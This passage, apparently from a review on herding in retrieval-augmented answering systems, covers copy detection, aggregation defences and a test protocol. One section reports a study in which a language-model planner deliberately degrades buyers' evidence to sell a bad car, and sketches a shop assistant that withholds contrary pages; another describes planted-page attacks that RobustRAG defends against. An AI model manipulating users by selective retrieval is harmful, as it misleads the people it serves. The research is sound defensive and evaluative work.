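Even when all results are public, people may leave some options untried. Suppose one weed treatment could save or waste an hour, and another could save or waste two. If someone tries the first early and it saves an hour, everyone can see that it works and may stick with it for good. Nobody then learns whether the second would have saved two hours, because whoever tried it would take the whole risk while everyone else shared the benefit.

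Search engines have a similar problem with pages that nobody has clicked. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, proposed giving such pages an occasional random boost. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Collect the pages that match the query.
2. Put the pages that no one has yet visited in a separate pool and shuffle it. Rank the rest by popularity.
3. Fill the first k − 1 places from the ranked list.
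4. For each later place, take the next page from the shuffled pool with probability r, and otherwise the next page from the ranked list.

Setting k to 2 protects the top result. If r is 0.1, a list of ten then contains 0.9 random pages on average, and 39% of lists contain none.

A RAG system could use a simpler version that fills exactly one place in ten at random. Suppose 200 relevant documents never make the top nine, and one of them is the page by the gardener who dug up the roots. If the system picks the tenth document at random from those 200, it includes that page once every 200 questions on average. If a thousand people a day ask about vinegar and dandelions, the model gets the page about five times a day. But nearly every answer loses its tenth-ranked document and gains one that is probably worse.

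That trade is worthwhile only if the system learns from it. Pandey and colleagues judge a ranking by quality per click, the average quality of the pages people visit over a long period. This measure includes both the harm from showing bad new pages and the later benefit from finding good ones. Once the system has found that a page is good, it can rank the page normally instead of relying on chance to show it.

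They tested the idea on a website with several thousand jokes and quotations, which 962 volunteers visited over 45 days. The site placed new items just below rank 20 for a randomly chosen half of the volunteers. The share of votes that rated an item funny was about 60% higher in that group. The test used a fixed position rather than a random one, so it supports promoting new pages more than placing them at random.

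It was also an easy case, because people know at once whether a joke is funny. A gardener has to wait weeks to learn whether advice about roots was right, and may never find out. If the system instead lets the model judge the random page next to nine pages that contradict it, the model may reject the page because it disagrees with the majority, which is the problem the random place was meant to solve. Having the model judge the page before it sees the others would avoid this.

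People can also refuse to explore. Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, worked out how often a website can recommend something unproven before its users stop following its recommendations. Take 100 new gardening guides, of which 40 are good, and readers who will open a guide only if it has at least an even chance of being good. The website has confirmed that four are good. If it recommends all 100 to everyone, each recommended guide has only a 40% chance of being good, so nobody opens any. If it instead recommends the four to everyone and each of the other 96 to a random sixth of readers, each reader gets about 20 recommendations, of which ten are good on average, so following them is just worthwhile. This reveals the quality of many more guides, which helps later readers.

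When new information can arrive at any time, the best policy starts with very few unproven recommendations, makes more as recommendations become more credible, and stops if no good news arrives. Che and Hörner conclude that random shuffling of search results must stay rare for the same reason. In a related 2014 model by Kremer, Mansour and Perry, an adviser who sees how earlier choices turned out can get some people to try the less promising option by giving only a recommendation and withholding the details.

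In both models, some people get worse advice so that later users can get better advice, and they can't tell when this is happening to them. That may be acceptable for advice about films, but it is harder to defend for questions about drug doses, where a system could test unfamiliar pages offline.

### Tracing copies to their origin

Copied claims are easiest to spot when they are wrong. Two encyclopedias that give the correct height of a mountain may rely on separate measurements, but if both are wrong by the same 37 metres, one probably copied the other or both used the same source. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava turned this idea into a statistical method in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009).

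Suppose two databases each get 20% of their facts wrong, and each fact has ten equally likely wrong answers. If one is a copier, it takes 80% of its entries from the other and looks up the rest. The table shows how likely each outcome is for a single fact.

| Outcome | If the two are independent | If one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 64% | 77% | × 1.2 |
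| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16% | × 40 |
| They differ | 36% | 7% | × 0.2 |

Ten shared correct answers multiply the odds of copying by about six, while two shared errors multiply them by about 1,600.

The method suits databases with many entries, but a web page about vinegar makes only a few claims. The main claim has only one possible wrong answer, so sharing it raises the odds of copying only about fourfold. Shared incidental details, such as the same wrong figure for vinegar's acidity or the same misspelled Latin name, are more useful. A natural mistake is weaker evidence of copying than a strange one, since many gardeners could independently conclude that vinegar works after seeing the leaves wither.

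Many systems already remove near-identical text, usually by checking how many short runs of words two documents share. This catches a news agency story reprinted in forty newspapers, but it misses a pair like "Spray the leaves with kitchen vinegar at noon and the weed is dead by evening" and "Household vinegar, applied in midday sun, finishes off dandelions the same day." These sentences share no run of three words, though one may be a rewording of the other. The count of near-identical news articles by Metales and colleagues therefore leaves out any copying that involved substantial rewriting.

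Software that compares meanings would catch this pair, but it could also mistake independent reports for copies. Two gardeners who each dug up roots and found them alive would write sentences with similar meanings, and deleting one as a duplicate would discard a real confirmation. Similar wording or meaning is only a clue that two reports share an origin. To establish that they do, the system has to follow links and citations, compare dates and look for shared peculiarities, but many pages give no source.

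If the system finds that seven pages all go back to one gardener, it could give the model only the earliest page, or all seven with a note that they share a source. When Metales and colleagues tried the second option, some models ignored the note and one rejected the claim. With those models, removing the copies looks safer than adding a note, although it could discard something a later writer had added or corrected.

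### Looking for disagreement

A lone dissenter sometimes knows more than the majority. Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate this with three people choosing whether to eat at a restaurant. Two are tourists with almost no information, and one is a local who knows how good it is. You see that two went in and one didn't, but you don't know which one was the local or in what order they chose. If the local had chosen first, the tourists would have copied the local, and all three would have made the same choice. The split means that the local chose later and was more likely than not the one who refused, so the minority's choice is the better one to follow.

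The example depends on a large gap in knowledge. If everyone's tests were equally good and nobody copied, the majority would be the better guide. But the survey gives a second reason to read dissenters. When checking takes effort or money and people see others' choices imperfectly, most people copy, and those who disagree with the crowd tend to be the ones who checked. On the vinegar question, a page saying that the roots survived may come from the only person in the thread who looked at them.

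To find such a page, a system can search for the opposite of the claim its first results support. If ten pages say that vinegar kills dandelions, it can search for "dandelions grew back after vinegar" and save a place or two among its results for what it finds. Goyal and colleagues similarly recommend that AI search on Reddit preserve substantively different views instead of collecting the most visible ones. They cite earlier work on ranking comments, in which sorting by popularity overrepresented the majority and filled the top places with near-repeats.

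Mixed evidence seems to help. In both GroupQA and the medical experiment, somewhat older models were harder to sway when they read documents from both sides.

The main objection is that looking for dissent creates false balance. A search of the open web will find pages disputing almost any claim, including pages arguing that the Earth is flat, so the existence of a dissenting page is almost no evidence against a claim. If a system fills half its places with each side, the even split results from that rule, not from the state of the evidence. The split could also mislead readers. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which AI summaries of online discussions changed people's impressions of what most participants thought.

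In principle, retrieval and weighting are separate steps. A system can read a crank's page and give it no weight, but it can't weigh a page it never retrieved. In practice, a language model often weighs pages as it reads them, and in the medical experiment a lone harmful page often pulled models away from the right answer. So searching for dissent can do harm when the popular claim is true. A system can limit that harm by keeping the share of dissenting pages small and by favouring pages that report an observation over pages that merely disagree.

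### When the intermediary has its own aims

All these designs give whoever runs the system more control over what people learn. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models an intermediary, called a planner, that decides how accurate each person's private evidence will be. People decide in turn and see all earlier choices. The planner doesn't know the truth, can't lie and can't pick only the facts it likes. Everyone knows how accurate their evidence is.

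As in the gardeners' cascade, people ignore their own evidence when it is less reliable than the public belief, and others then learn nothing from their choices. A planner that wants people to be right follows one of three policies, depending on the public belief. When belief is close to even, the planner pays for perfect evidence if it can afford to. When belief is somewhat stronger, it pays for just enough accuracy to keep people's choices informative. For example, if people are already 80% sure that vinegar works and their tests are right 70% of the time, the planner pays to raise the tests' accuracy to 80%. When belief is very strong, it spends nothing. A planner that cares only about the current person stops spending sooner, because it ignores what later people would have learned from that person's choice.

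A planner that wants everyone to say yes, whether or not yes is true, sometimes makes people's evidence less accurate. Suppose public belief in yes is 68%, and people's own evidence would normally be 70% accurate. People would still act on that evidence, and a few who said no could change the group's answer. If the planner cuts accuracy to just under 68%, everyone says yes and public belief never moves again. The planner needs almost no resources to do this. When belief leans heavily toward no, the same planner may use resources to make evidence more accurate than usual, as a last chance to change the group's mind.

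Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model, EXAONE Deep 32B, played the car buyers, the planner and the advertisement writer. The planner's choices were within 10% of the theoretical optimum for most levels of public belief. When the car was bad and the planner wanted to sell it, buyers' welfare was 40% to 50% lower than with no intervention, both in theory and in the simulation. The instructions told the planner its goal, that buyers learn from each other and that it could lower accuracy as well as raise it. The simulation therefore shows that the model could carry out such a strategy when given these instructions, but it didn't test whether the model would adopt one unprompted. It also didn't involve real buyers or retrieval.

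A retriever can lower accuracy in much the same way by returning vague pages instead of precise ones, without hiding or inventing anything. For example, a shop that sells horticultural vinegar could run an assistant that finds ten honest accounts of withered leaves but never searches for what happened to the roots. The assistant's users would be worse off than the people in the model, who knew how good their evidence was.

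## Combining sources without simply counting them

Even well-chosen pages can lead to a bad answer if the model treats each one as a vote. Some designs keep the same retrieved pages but change how the model uses them.

Since a group learns more from its members' evidence than from their choices, an answering system can give its model what each writer observed instead of what each concluded. For a popular page about vinegar, the model might get a note that the writer sprayed twelve plants, saw brown leaves a day later, never checked the roots and got the idea from a video. It would not get the page's conclusion or its 2,300 upvotes. The note includes the video because five other pages may have used the same one.

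Passing on only some of the evidence may not prevent a wrong cascade, as with Jain and Krishnamurthy's agents. If a page gives no evidence, hiding the size of the majority might help. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a firm that combines three employees' recommendations into a single yes or no. A supervisor who can't tell whether the vote was three to none or two to one has more reason to use their own information, and the firm sometimes makes a better decision as a result.

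### Reading each page separately

The survey also covers a firm that can either have employees announce their recommendations in turn or have each report privately to a manager. Private reports prevent wrong cascades and make employees less likely to rely on each other's research. A RAG system can imitate private reporting by giving a language model one page at a time, collecting an answer for each page, and then combining the answers.

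Reading each page separately keeps one page from affecting how the model reads the next, but it can't correct for copying that happened before retrieval. If seven bloggers took the vinegar tip from one thread, the model will still get a yes from each blog.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used separate reading to defend against planted pages. Its system, RobustRAG, was the first such defence with a mathematical guarantee. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote among the answers from each page. If it reads ten pages and an attacker plants one, the planted page pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine page and leaves nine. If six of those support yes and three support no, the attacker can raise the noes to four at most, so the answer stays yes whatever the planted page contains. In general, if the leading answer is ahead by more than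 k votes among the remaining genuine pages, k planted pages can't change the result.

Written answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded in many ways. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer using only those keywords. Each answer counts at most once toward each keyword, so repeating text on a planted page doesn't give it more weight. Another version adds up the model's next-word probabilities across the pages.

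Using Mistral-7B and ten pages, RobustRAG answered 81% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly when there was no attack. For 71% of the questions, the answer was guaranteed to stay correct even if an attacker planted one page. For short written answers, the guarantee covered only 26% to 38% of questions, depending on the model, the question set and the version of RobustRAG. Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case. In one test, a planted page made an ordinary Mistral system give the attacker's answer 80% of the time, compared with 15% for RobustRAG's keyword version. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. The models tested, which also included Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, are now very old, but the argument about votes doesn't depend on the model.

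The guarantee protects whichever answer most genuine pages support, even if that answer is wrong. If eight of nine genuine pages repeat the vinegar tip, the page by the gardener who dug up the roots can't change the answer, just as an attacker's page can't. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs useful pages to outnumber malicious ones, and it couldn't guarantee anything when five of the ten pages were bad.

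Reading each page separately also works poorly when an answer depends on two pages together, for example when one gives the depth of dandelion roots and another gives how far vinegar soaks into soil. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones.

### Comparing reasons as well as answers

Unlike a vote, MADAM-RAG, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the reasons behind each answer. It gives each page to a separate copy of the same model, called an agent, which answers from that page alone. Another call to the model, called the aggregator, then combines the agents' answers into one and explains it. Each agent reads the combined answer and explanation, then keeps or revises its own answer. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer.

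Wang and colleagues also built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. One is about when Michael Jordan was born, and the name could refer to the basketball player or a professor. Each question has one to three correct answers, and each of those has one to three supporting documents. The researchers added at most two documents with false answers and at most two irrelevant ones. A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and no false ones.

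The table compares MADAM-RAG with a model that reads all the documents together. FaithEval is an existing test in which documents conflict but only one answer is right.

| Model | FaithEval, read together | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, read together | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

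The gains are large on FaithEval and much smaller on RAMDocs, where Llama's gain could be due to chance. Most of Llama's improvement on FaithEval came before any debate. A single round of separate reading and aggregation reached 37.8%, and the later rounds added 5.3 points.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the number of supporting documents alone affects the result, using 200 questions that each had two correct answers. They kept one accurate document for the first answer and increased the number of accurate documents for the second from one to three. When Llama read them together, its accuracy fell by up to 8%, which the researchers attribute to the model leaving out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less.

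It struggled more with repeated falsehoods. The researchers started with one document for each of two correct answers and added up to three that supported a false one. When Llama read all the documents together, its accuracy fell by 46% as the false ones were added. MADAM-RAG was more accurate at each level of misinformation, but its accuracy also fell.

The debate could cause herding, because each agent is shown the group's conclusion from the second round on. With the aggregator, responses from later rounds contained fewer errors but omitted slightly more correct answers. This could be because agents with correct documents sometimes switched to the group's conclusion, but there are other possible explanations.

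### Learning which sources to trust from agreement

Equal votes also waste information if some sources are usually right and others usually wrong. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose a system called RA-RAG that estimates each source's reliability without knowing any correct answers. A source here is something like a website, with many documents. The method works as follows:

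1. Prepare a set of check questions and give each source a weight of 1.
2. Answer every question from each source's documents separately. Replace any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know".
3. For each question, group answers that mean the same thing and add up the weights of the sources behind each group. Treat the group with the highest total as correct for now.
4. Calculate each source's estimated reliability, ŵ, as the share of its answers that match these provisional ones. Leave out the "I don't know" answers.
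5. Set each source's weight to Nŵ − 1, where N is the number of sources, and return to step 3 until the weights settle.

To answer a new question, RA-RAG works down the list from the most reliable source, stops when four have given relevant answers, and takes a weighted vote. With 1,000 sources, GPT-4o mini needed about nine calls per question and was right 76.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% when it used every source.

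Hwang and colleagues tested the method with nine artificial sources. Good sources gave true information 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on one set of questions.

| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Weights based on true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 74% | 75% |
| 4 | 46% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
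| 5 | 41% | 56% | 67% | 67% |
| 7 | 29% | 33% | 56% | 56% |

RA-RAG did about as well as a vote that used the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were bad. This was possible because agreement between sources was an excellent sign of reliability in this test. The researchers wrote nine wrong answers to each question, and a source with false information picked one at random, independently of the other sources. Two good sources therefore give the same answer to about 81% of the questions that both cover, while two bad ones do so only about 10% of the time.

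On the web, bad sources often agree because they copied the same page or made the same natural mistake. The RA-RAG experiments don't test this. Xiang and colleagues allow for coordinated planted pages, but their guarantee holds only when there are few of them, and it doesn't cover genuine pages that share an error. Wang and colleagues tested repeated falsehoods but didn't test whether their system could detect copies.

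### Three sources, one of them a copy

Copying between sources can mislead RA-RAG. For example, suppose source A is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, B copies A, and C does its own research and is right on 90%.

All three start with a weight of 1. A and B always agree, so they win every vote, and each gets an estimated reliability of 100%. C agrees with them only when all three are right or all three are wrong, which happens on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of questions. The new weights are 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 for A and for B, and 3 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.74 for C. A and B now outvote C by 4 to 0.74, so further rounds change nothing.

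The next table compares this with a case in which B does its own research but is still right only 60% of the time.

| | B copies A | B does its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reliability of A and B | 100% | 76% |
| Estimated reliability of C | 58% | 82% |
| Final answers that are right | 60% | 79% |

When all three sources are independent, the method correctly ranks C first, although its answers are still worse than C's alone. When B copies A, the method ranks C last.

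Detecting the copy and removing B would help, but it wouldn't be enough. With only A and C left, every disagreement is a tie, and their agreement can't show which is better. The system would need outside evidence, such as questions with known answers.

Hwang and colleagues also tested their method on real sources, using news articles to check claims by two politicians and a breaking-news account on X. They estimated that 18%, 54% and 66% of the claims were true; the actual figures were 17%, 61% and 74%. These results are encouraging for widely covered claims, but news articles aren't fully independent checks because outlets often reprint each other's stories. Hwang and colleagues warn that the method is harder to apply to specialised topics, where there are few sources to compare.

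### Telling the model about the publisher

A system can also use outside ratings of how reliable sources are. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested this with CONFACT, a set of 611 fact-checked claims. GPT-4 had judged that Google's top ten results for each claim included pages on both sides, and human annotators confirmed this for 287 of the claims. The researchers turned each claim into a yes-or-no question for versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Mistral.

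On the full set, a majority vote among separately read paragraphs was right about 80% of the time, the same as a system that always answered no, because no was correct for 486 of the 611 claims. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure because it weights true and false claims equally. The vote scored 46% on it, and always answering no would score 44%. When Llama read the paragraphs together, its macro-F1 score was 66%, though its accuracy was lower than the vote's, at 71%.

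The researchers then gave the models descriptions of each publisher's reliability from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, along with the paragraphs. This raised Llama's F1 score from 66.1% to 68.0% and Mistral's from 70.8% to 73.1%. Using credibility scores earlier, to help rank the paragraphs, lowered their F1 scores to 62.8% and 67.8%. Ge and colleagues suggest that trusted publishers don't always have the most relevant evidence, and that a single score leaves out details found in a description. They mention a 10-point F1 gain for Llama, but their results table shows a gain of about three points at most when the prompting method stays the same.

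In another version, the model answered from each paragraph separately, gave its reasons, and then used those reasons to settle any conflicts. This raised the F1 score from 46% for the plain vote to between 64% and 68%. We can't attribute the improvement to the reasons alone, because this version also included the publisher descriptions. Reading all the paragraphs together with those descriptions worked about as well for Llama and clearly better for the other two models.

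Reliability ratings also don't show whether a publisher did its own research or copied another's.

### Instructions to resist a majority

The simplest fix would be to tell the model not to follow the crowd. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested such instructions on 23 downloadable models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading that several other models had all given a different answer. When four other models agreed on a wrong answer, the tested models abandoned 23% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They abandoned 55% on GPQA, which has hard science questions, and 71% on SimpleQA, which asks for specific facts.

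A model that ignored everyone would avoid these errors, but it would also reject useful corrections. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured both resistance, the share of correct answers a model keeps when the group is wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when the group is right.

Instructions that asked for an immediate answer raised resistance but also lowered receptivity. Reflection, the strongest such instruction from earlier research, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo's own instruction, which told the model to judge each answer on its merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name, raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. At these rates, Reflection is worthwhile only if cases where the model is right and the group is wrong are about twice as common as the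 reverse.

Step-by-step reasoning avoided this trade-off on MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, raising resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on remembering facts, it had little effect on either. Hussain and Nielbo expect retrieval to help in such cases by providing an outside check, but they didn't test this. The check would also have to be independent of the crowd, so another page repeating the vinegar tip wouldn't count.

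A wrong group became slightly more persuasive when it added a one-line reason, and less persuasive when it claimed certainty. Passing on reasons therefore doesn't protect a model that can't tell good ones from bad. A single correct dissenter reduced reversals on MMLU from 23% to 15%, but an instruction that introduced a second wrong answer hardly helped.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in four small, older models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered a question and then saw answers from six simulated peers. Asking the model to reconsider reduced the share of correct answers it abandoned when all six peers were wrong, from 64% to 41%, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected when all six were right, from 53% to 33%.

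The paper's title refers to a comparison with mixed groups of peers. Models abandoned 16% of their correct answers when the group was mixed and 63% when all six peers were wrong. They corrected 33% of their wrong answers when the group was mixed and 52% when all six peers were right, a smaller increase. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two increases, because three of the six peers in the mixed group already gave the right answer, while the other three each gave a different wrong one. Switching to six wrong peers was therefore a bigger change than switching to six right ones. The researchers also point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

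Qu and colleagues found that models were more likely to follow peers with labels such as "team leader", whether those peers were right or wrong. They recommend checking other agents' answers instead of counting them as votes. Both experiments used answers from simulated peers, so they provide only indirect evidence of how models would treat retrieved documents.

### Answers that report the disagreement

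If the system can't settle a dispute, it can describe the disagreement in its answer. For the vinegar question, it might say, "Seven pages recommend vinegar, but they all seem to rely on one test that checked only the leaves. Three people who separately checked the roots found them alive." This answer presents one investigation against three, rather than seven pages against three. That difference reversed the conclusion in the earlier calculation. If the system can't tell whether the seven pages are copies, it can say that the conclusion depends on whether they are.

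RobustRAG, MADAM-RAG and RA-RAG don't produce such counts, because they combine answers without tracing where each page got its claim. MADAM-RAG comes closest to reporting disagreement, since it can give several answers with explanations. But when a question in RAMDocs has more than one correct answer, each answer is true of a different person with the same name. If one side of a real dispute is wrong, the scoring rule favors leaving that side out, even if readers would benefit from knowing why the claim is false.

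There is little evidence on how such answers affect readers. Ge and colleagues had four language-technology researchers judge 20 CONFACT claims. The researchers were right 49% of the time without information about publishers, 50% with expert ratings, and 48% with both ratings and AI-written descriptions. The test was far too small to detect a modest benefit.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) looked at how models respond when users' questions contain false assumptions. The models sometimes mixed corrections with agreement and hedging. In a study with 300 online participants, a correction's phrasing and structure were related to how well it changed people's beliefs. An answer that begins "many gardeners report good results with vinegar" might therefore leave readers believing the tip, even if it mentions the roots later. However, the study concerned users' misconceptions rather than disagreements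 between sources.

Neither study tested whether readers do better with a count of independent origins than with a count of pages. Enke and Zimmermann's experiments give some reason to expect they would, because people could mostly correct for overlap once they noticed it.

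## How to test an answering system for herding

These designs are hard to judge from their answers alone. A system that recommends vinegar may have followed a crowd, or it may have properly weighed seven independent tests. To tell which, testers have to know where each document's claim came from, and the surest way to know is for them to write the documents.

The protocol below is a proposal. Researchers have run several parts of it, on different models and for different purposes.

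### One question, worked through

The test uses a question about something that doesn't exist, such as whether a new spray kills the roots of an invented weed, so that the model can't answer from what it learned in training. A program picks the true answer by coin toss. It then simulates tests of the spray that are right 70% of the time and writes web pages that report the results. The user supplies private evidence, here a laboratory report that is right 90% of the time. The prompt states both percentages.

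Suppose four pages say the spray works and the laboratory report says it doesn't. If the pages describe four separate tests, the odds that the spray works are (7/3)⁴ / 9, or 3.3 to 1, a 77% chance. If all four repeat one test, and would have repeated it whatever it found, the odds are (7/3) / 9, a 21% chance. These probabilities are the Bayesian benchmark, which is what a perfect reasoner would conclude from what the system could read. If the pages gave no clue to their origins, and separate tests and a single repeated test were equally likely beforehand, the benchmark would be 25% in both versions.

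The table shows the answers three systems would give when the pages do reveal their origins. The gap is the system's figure minus the benchmark, so a positive gap means the system leans too far towards the majority.

| How the system treats the pages | Four separate tests (benchmark 77%) | One test, repeated (benchmark 21%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every page | 77%, gap 0 | 77%, gap +56 |
| Treats all agreeing pages as one test | 21%, gap −56 | 21%, gap 0 |
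| Uses the origins | 77%, gap 0 | 21%, gap 0 |

Each of the first two systems gets one version exactly right, so a test needs both.

The main measure is the herding rate, which is how often a system sides with the majority when the benchmark contradicts the majority. The contrarian rate is how often the system rejects the majority answer when the benchmark supports it. A system that always rejects the majority answer has a herding rate of zero and a contrarian rate of 100%.

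Testers should score each answer against the benchmark rather than the truth, because luck plays a large part in any single item. When four pages repeat one test, the spray still works 21% of the time, so even a perfect reasoner would be wrong on about one in five such items.

### Why obeying a rule is not enough

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) ran the closest existing version of this test in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. They generated 2,976 cases, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that issued three reports each. Every report was right 65% of the time. They varied how closely the errors in one source's reports matched, from unrelated to identical. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.7 and 1.3 at the two intermediate settings, and one when their errors were identical. The models saw all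 of these settings.

They also tried a common remedy, telling the models to count each source once. When a source's reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse. Their average squared distance from the exact probability rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Following the rule exactly would produce almost the same error, so both models must have been nearly perfect on these cases without the instruction.

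GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 cases, and its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and improved them by about as much when the reports were copies. A test that rewarded models for discounting repeated sources would have ranked these four models in the wrong order on the independent reports.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to signs of reliability and independence, similarly warns that sensitivity to these signs does not measure correctness. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected when three reports shared a source but then rejected the claim altogether. Models can also give too little weight to the crowd. In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, simulated buyers overreacted to private signals that contradicted their beliefs, so they needed a stronger public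 belief than theory predicts to enter a cascade.

A test should also ask for a probability, or at least let the system say that it doesn't know, because forcing it to choose between true and false can hide most of the effect of repetition. When Metales and colleagues made Gemini 2.5 Pro choose, it was not clearly more likely to accept an invented claim after three copies of a report than after one. When they also let it answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three copies.

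### Changing one thing at a time

When a test changes two things at once, it can be unclear which one caused the result. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, one private clue of stated reliability and the opinions of one to three equally reliable experts. When each clue or opinion was right 67% or 70% of the time, the models gave all the evidence too little weight. At 55%, they gave the experts more than 1.5 times the proper weight and their own clue about 0.8 times. The study concludes that uncertainty pushes models towards the group. But the 55% cases were all about law, the 67% cases about medicine and the 70% cases about investment, so the subject could be responsible.

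For the spray question, testers would hold everything else fixed and vary these factors in turn:

| What changes | Versions | What the benchmark does |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agreeing pages | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | Rises for separate tests, stays put for copies |
| Origin of the pages | Separate tests or one repeated | Falls from 77% to 21% with four pages |
| Wording of the copies | Identical or reworded | Stays put |
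| Order | Majority first or last | Stays put |
| Visible popularity | No score, 3 upvotes or 2,300 | Stays put, if the voters had no evidence |

The prompt has to say that the voters had never tried the spray. Otherwise a high score could reasonably count as evidence.

The earliest claim should be true in some items and false in others. If the simulated tests are right 70% of the time, the earliest claim will be true in about 70% of items. Testers who want more items with a false earliest claim can generate extra ones and give them less weight in the averages, as Shao and colleagues did with unusual combinations of reports.

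Adding pages also makes the prompt longer, which can change answers by itself. Metales and colleagues checked this by placing three copies among seven reports about other subjects, to match the length of a prompt with ten copies. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of claims after three copies alone, 40% in the padded version and 44% after ten copies. Length alone could explain why it accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Length can't explain the same pattern in phi4, which accepted 93% in the padded version and 50% after ten copies. But phi4 sometimes hit the length limit before it finished reasoning when the prompt contained five or ten reports, and the researchers counted those unfinished answers as rejections.

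An invented weed can't show how a system treats subjects covered in its training, so testers also need real questions with settled answers, such as whether a medical treatment works. For these questions, the model's built-in knowledge is part of the evidence, which makes the benchmark an estimate, so testers would first record the model's answer without documents. They should also choose the false claims carefully. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a wrong answer more often when it is already plausible to them, so a test that plants arbitrary errors can miss the most dangerous cases.

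### How many questions a test needs

Some of the differences that matter are small. Suppose distinct documents reverse a system's answer on 70% of questions and copies reverse it on 76%, roughly the gap that Naphade found for several models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

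questions. With 0.70 and 0.76, that is 7.84 × 0.3924 / 0.0036, or about 850 per condition and 1,700 in all. With 200 questions per condition, about the number in Naphade's tests, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points.

Asking the same questions in both conditions can reduce the number of questions needed. If the system's answer changes between conditions on 20% of questions, about 430 questions are enough. But this works only if the system tends to answer a question the same way each time. When Metales and colleagues replaced one report with three copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 34 of 80 claims, 22 towards true and 12 towards false. We would expect about as many changes if its two verdicts on each claim were unrelated, and at that rate reusing the questions does not reduce the number needed.

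Asking the same question ten times shows how much the system's answers vary by chance, but it doesn't replace asking ten different questions, because a quirk of the repeated question will affect all ten answers.

### Finding the stage at fault

If a system herds, either its retriever or its model could be responsible. In the earlier vinegar example, seven of the ten pages repeat one successful test and three report separate failures. The benchmark for all ten is a 16% chance that vinegar works. The retriever might pass on only the five most popular pages, all copies of the successful test. From those five, a perfect reasoner who didn't know what the retriever had left out would estimate a 70% chance, while a model that counts every page as a separate test would estimate 99%.

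The total error is 83 points. The retriever accounts for 54 of them, the difference between 16% and 70%, and the model accounts for the other 29. The next table shows why testers need to replace each stage separately and then both together.

| | Five most popular pages | All ten pages |
|---|---|---|
| Model that counts every page | 99% | 97% |
| Model that allows for copying | 70% | 16% |

A tester who replaced only the retriever would see the answer move from 99% to 97% and might conclude that retrieval was fine.

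To test the model, researchers give it a fixed set of documents so that the retriever can't affect the result. The set should be as large as the one the product uses, since the agents studied by Baumann and Starnini responded very differently to 2 of 10 accounts than to 20 of 100. To test the retriever, researchers keep the model fixed and compare its answers from the usual search results with its answers from a set that includes the overlooked first-hand pages. They also repeat each query to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Goyal and colleagues traced nearly all the variation between runs of Reddit Answers to retrieval, so two answers from that system could easily differ because it retrieved different threads.

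Asking the model which document influenced its answer is unreliable, since Llama-3.1-70B usually named the wrong one in Naphade's test. Removing documents one at a time is slower but more reliable.

Outside testers usually can't swap parts of a commercial product. They can paste a fixed set of documents into the chat, which tests the model, and they can compare the sources listed in a search answer with pages the product could have found. Both methods are incomplete because the product may treat pasted documents differently from retrieved ones and may use pages it doesn't list.

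### When the model recognises the experiment

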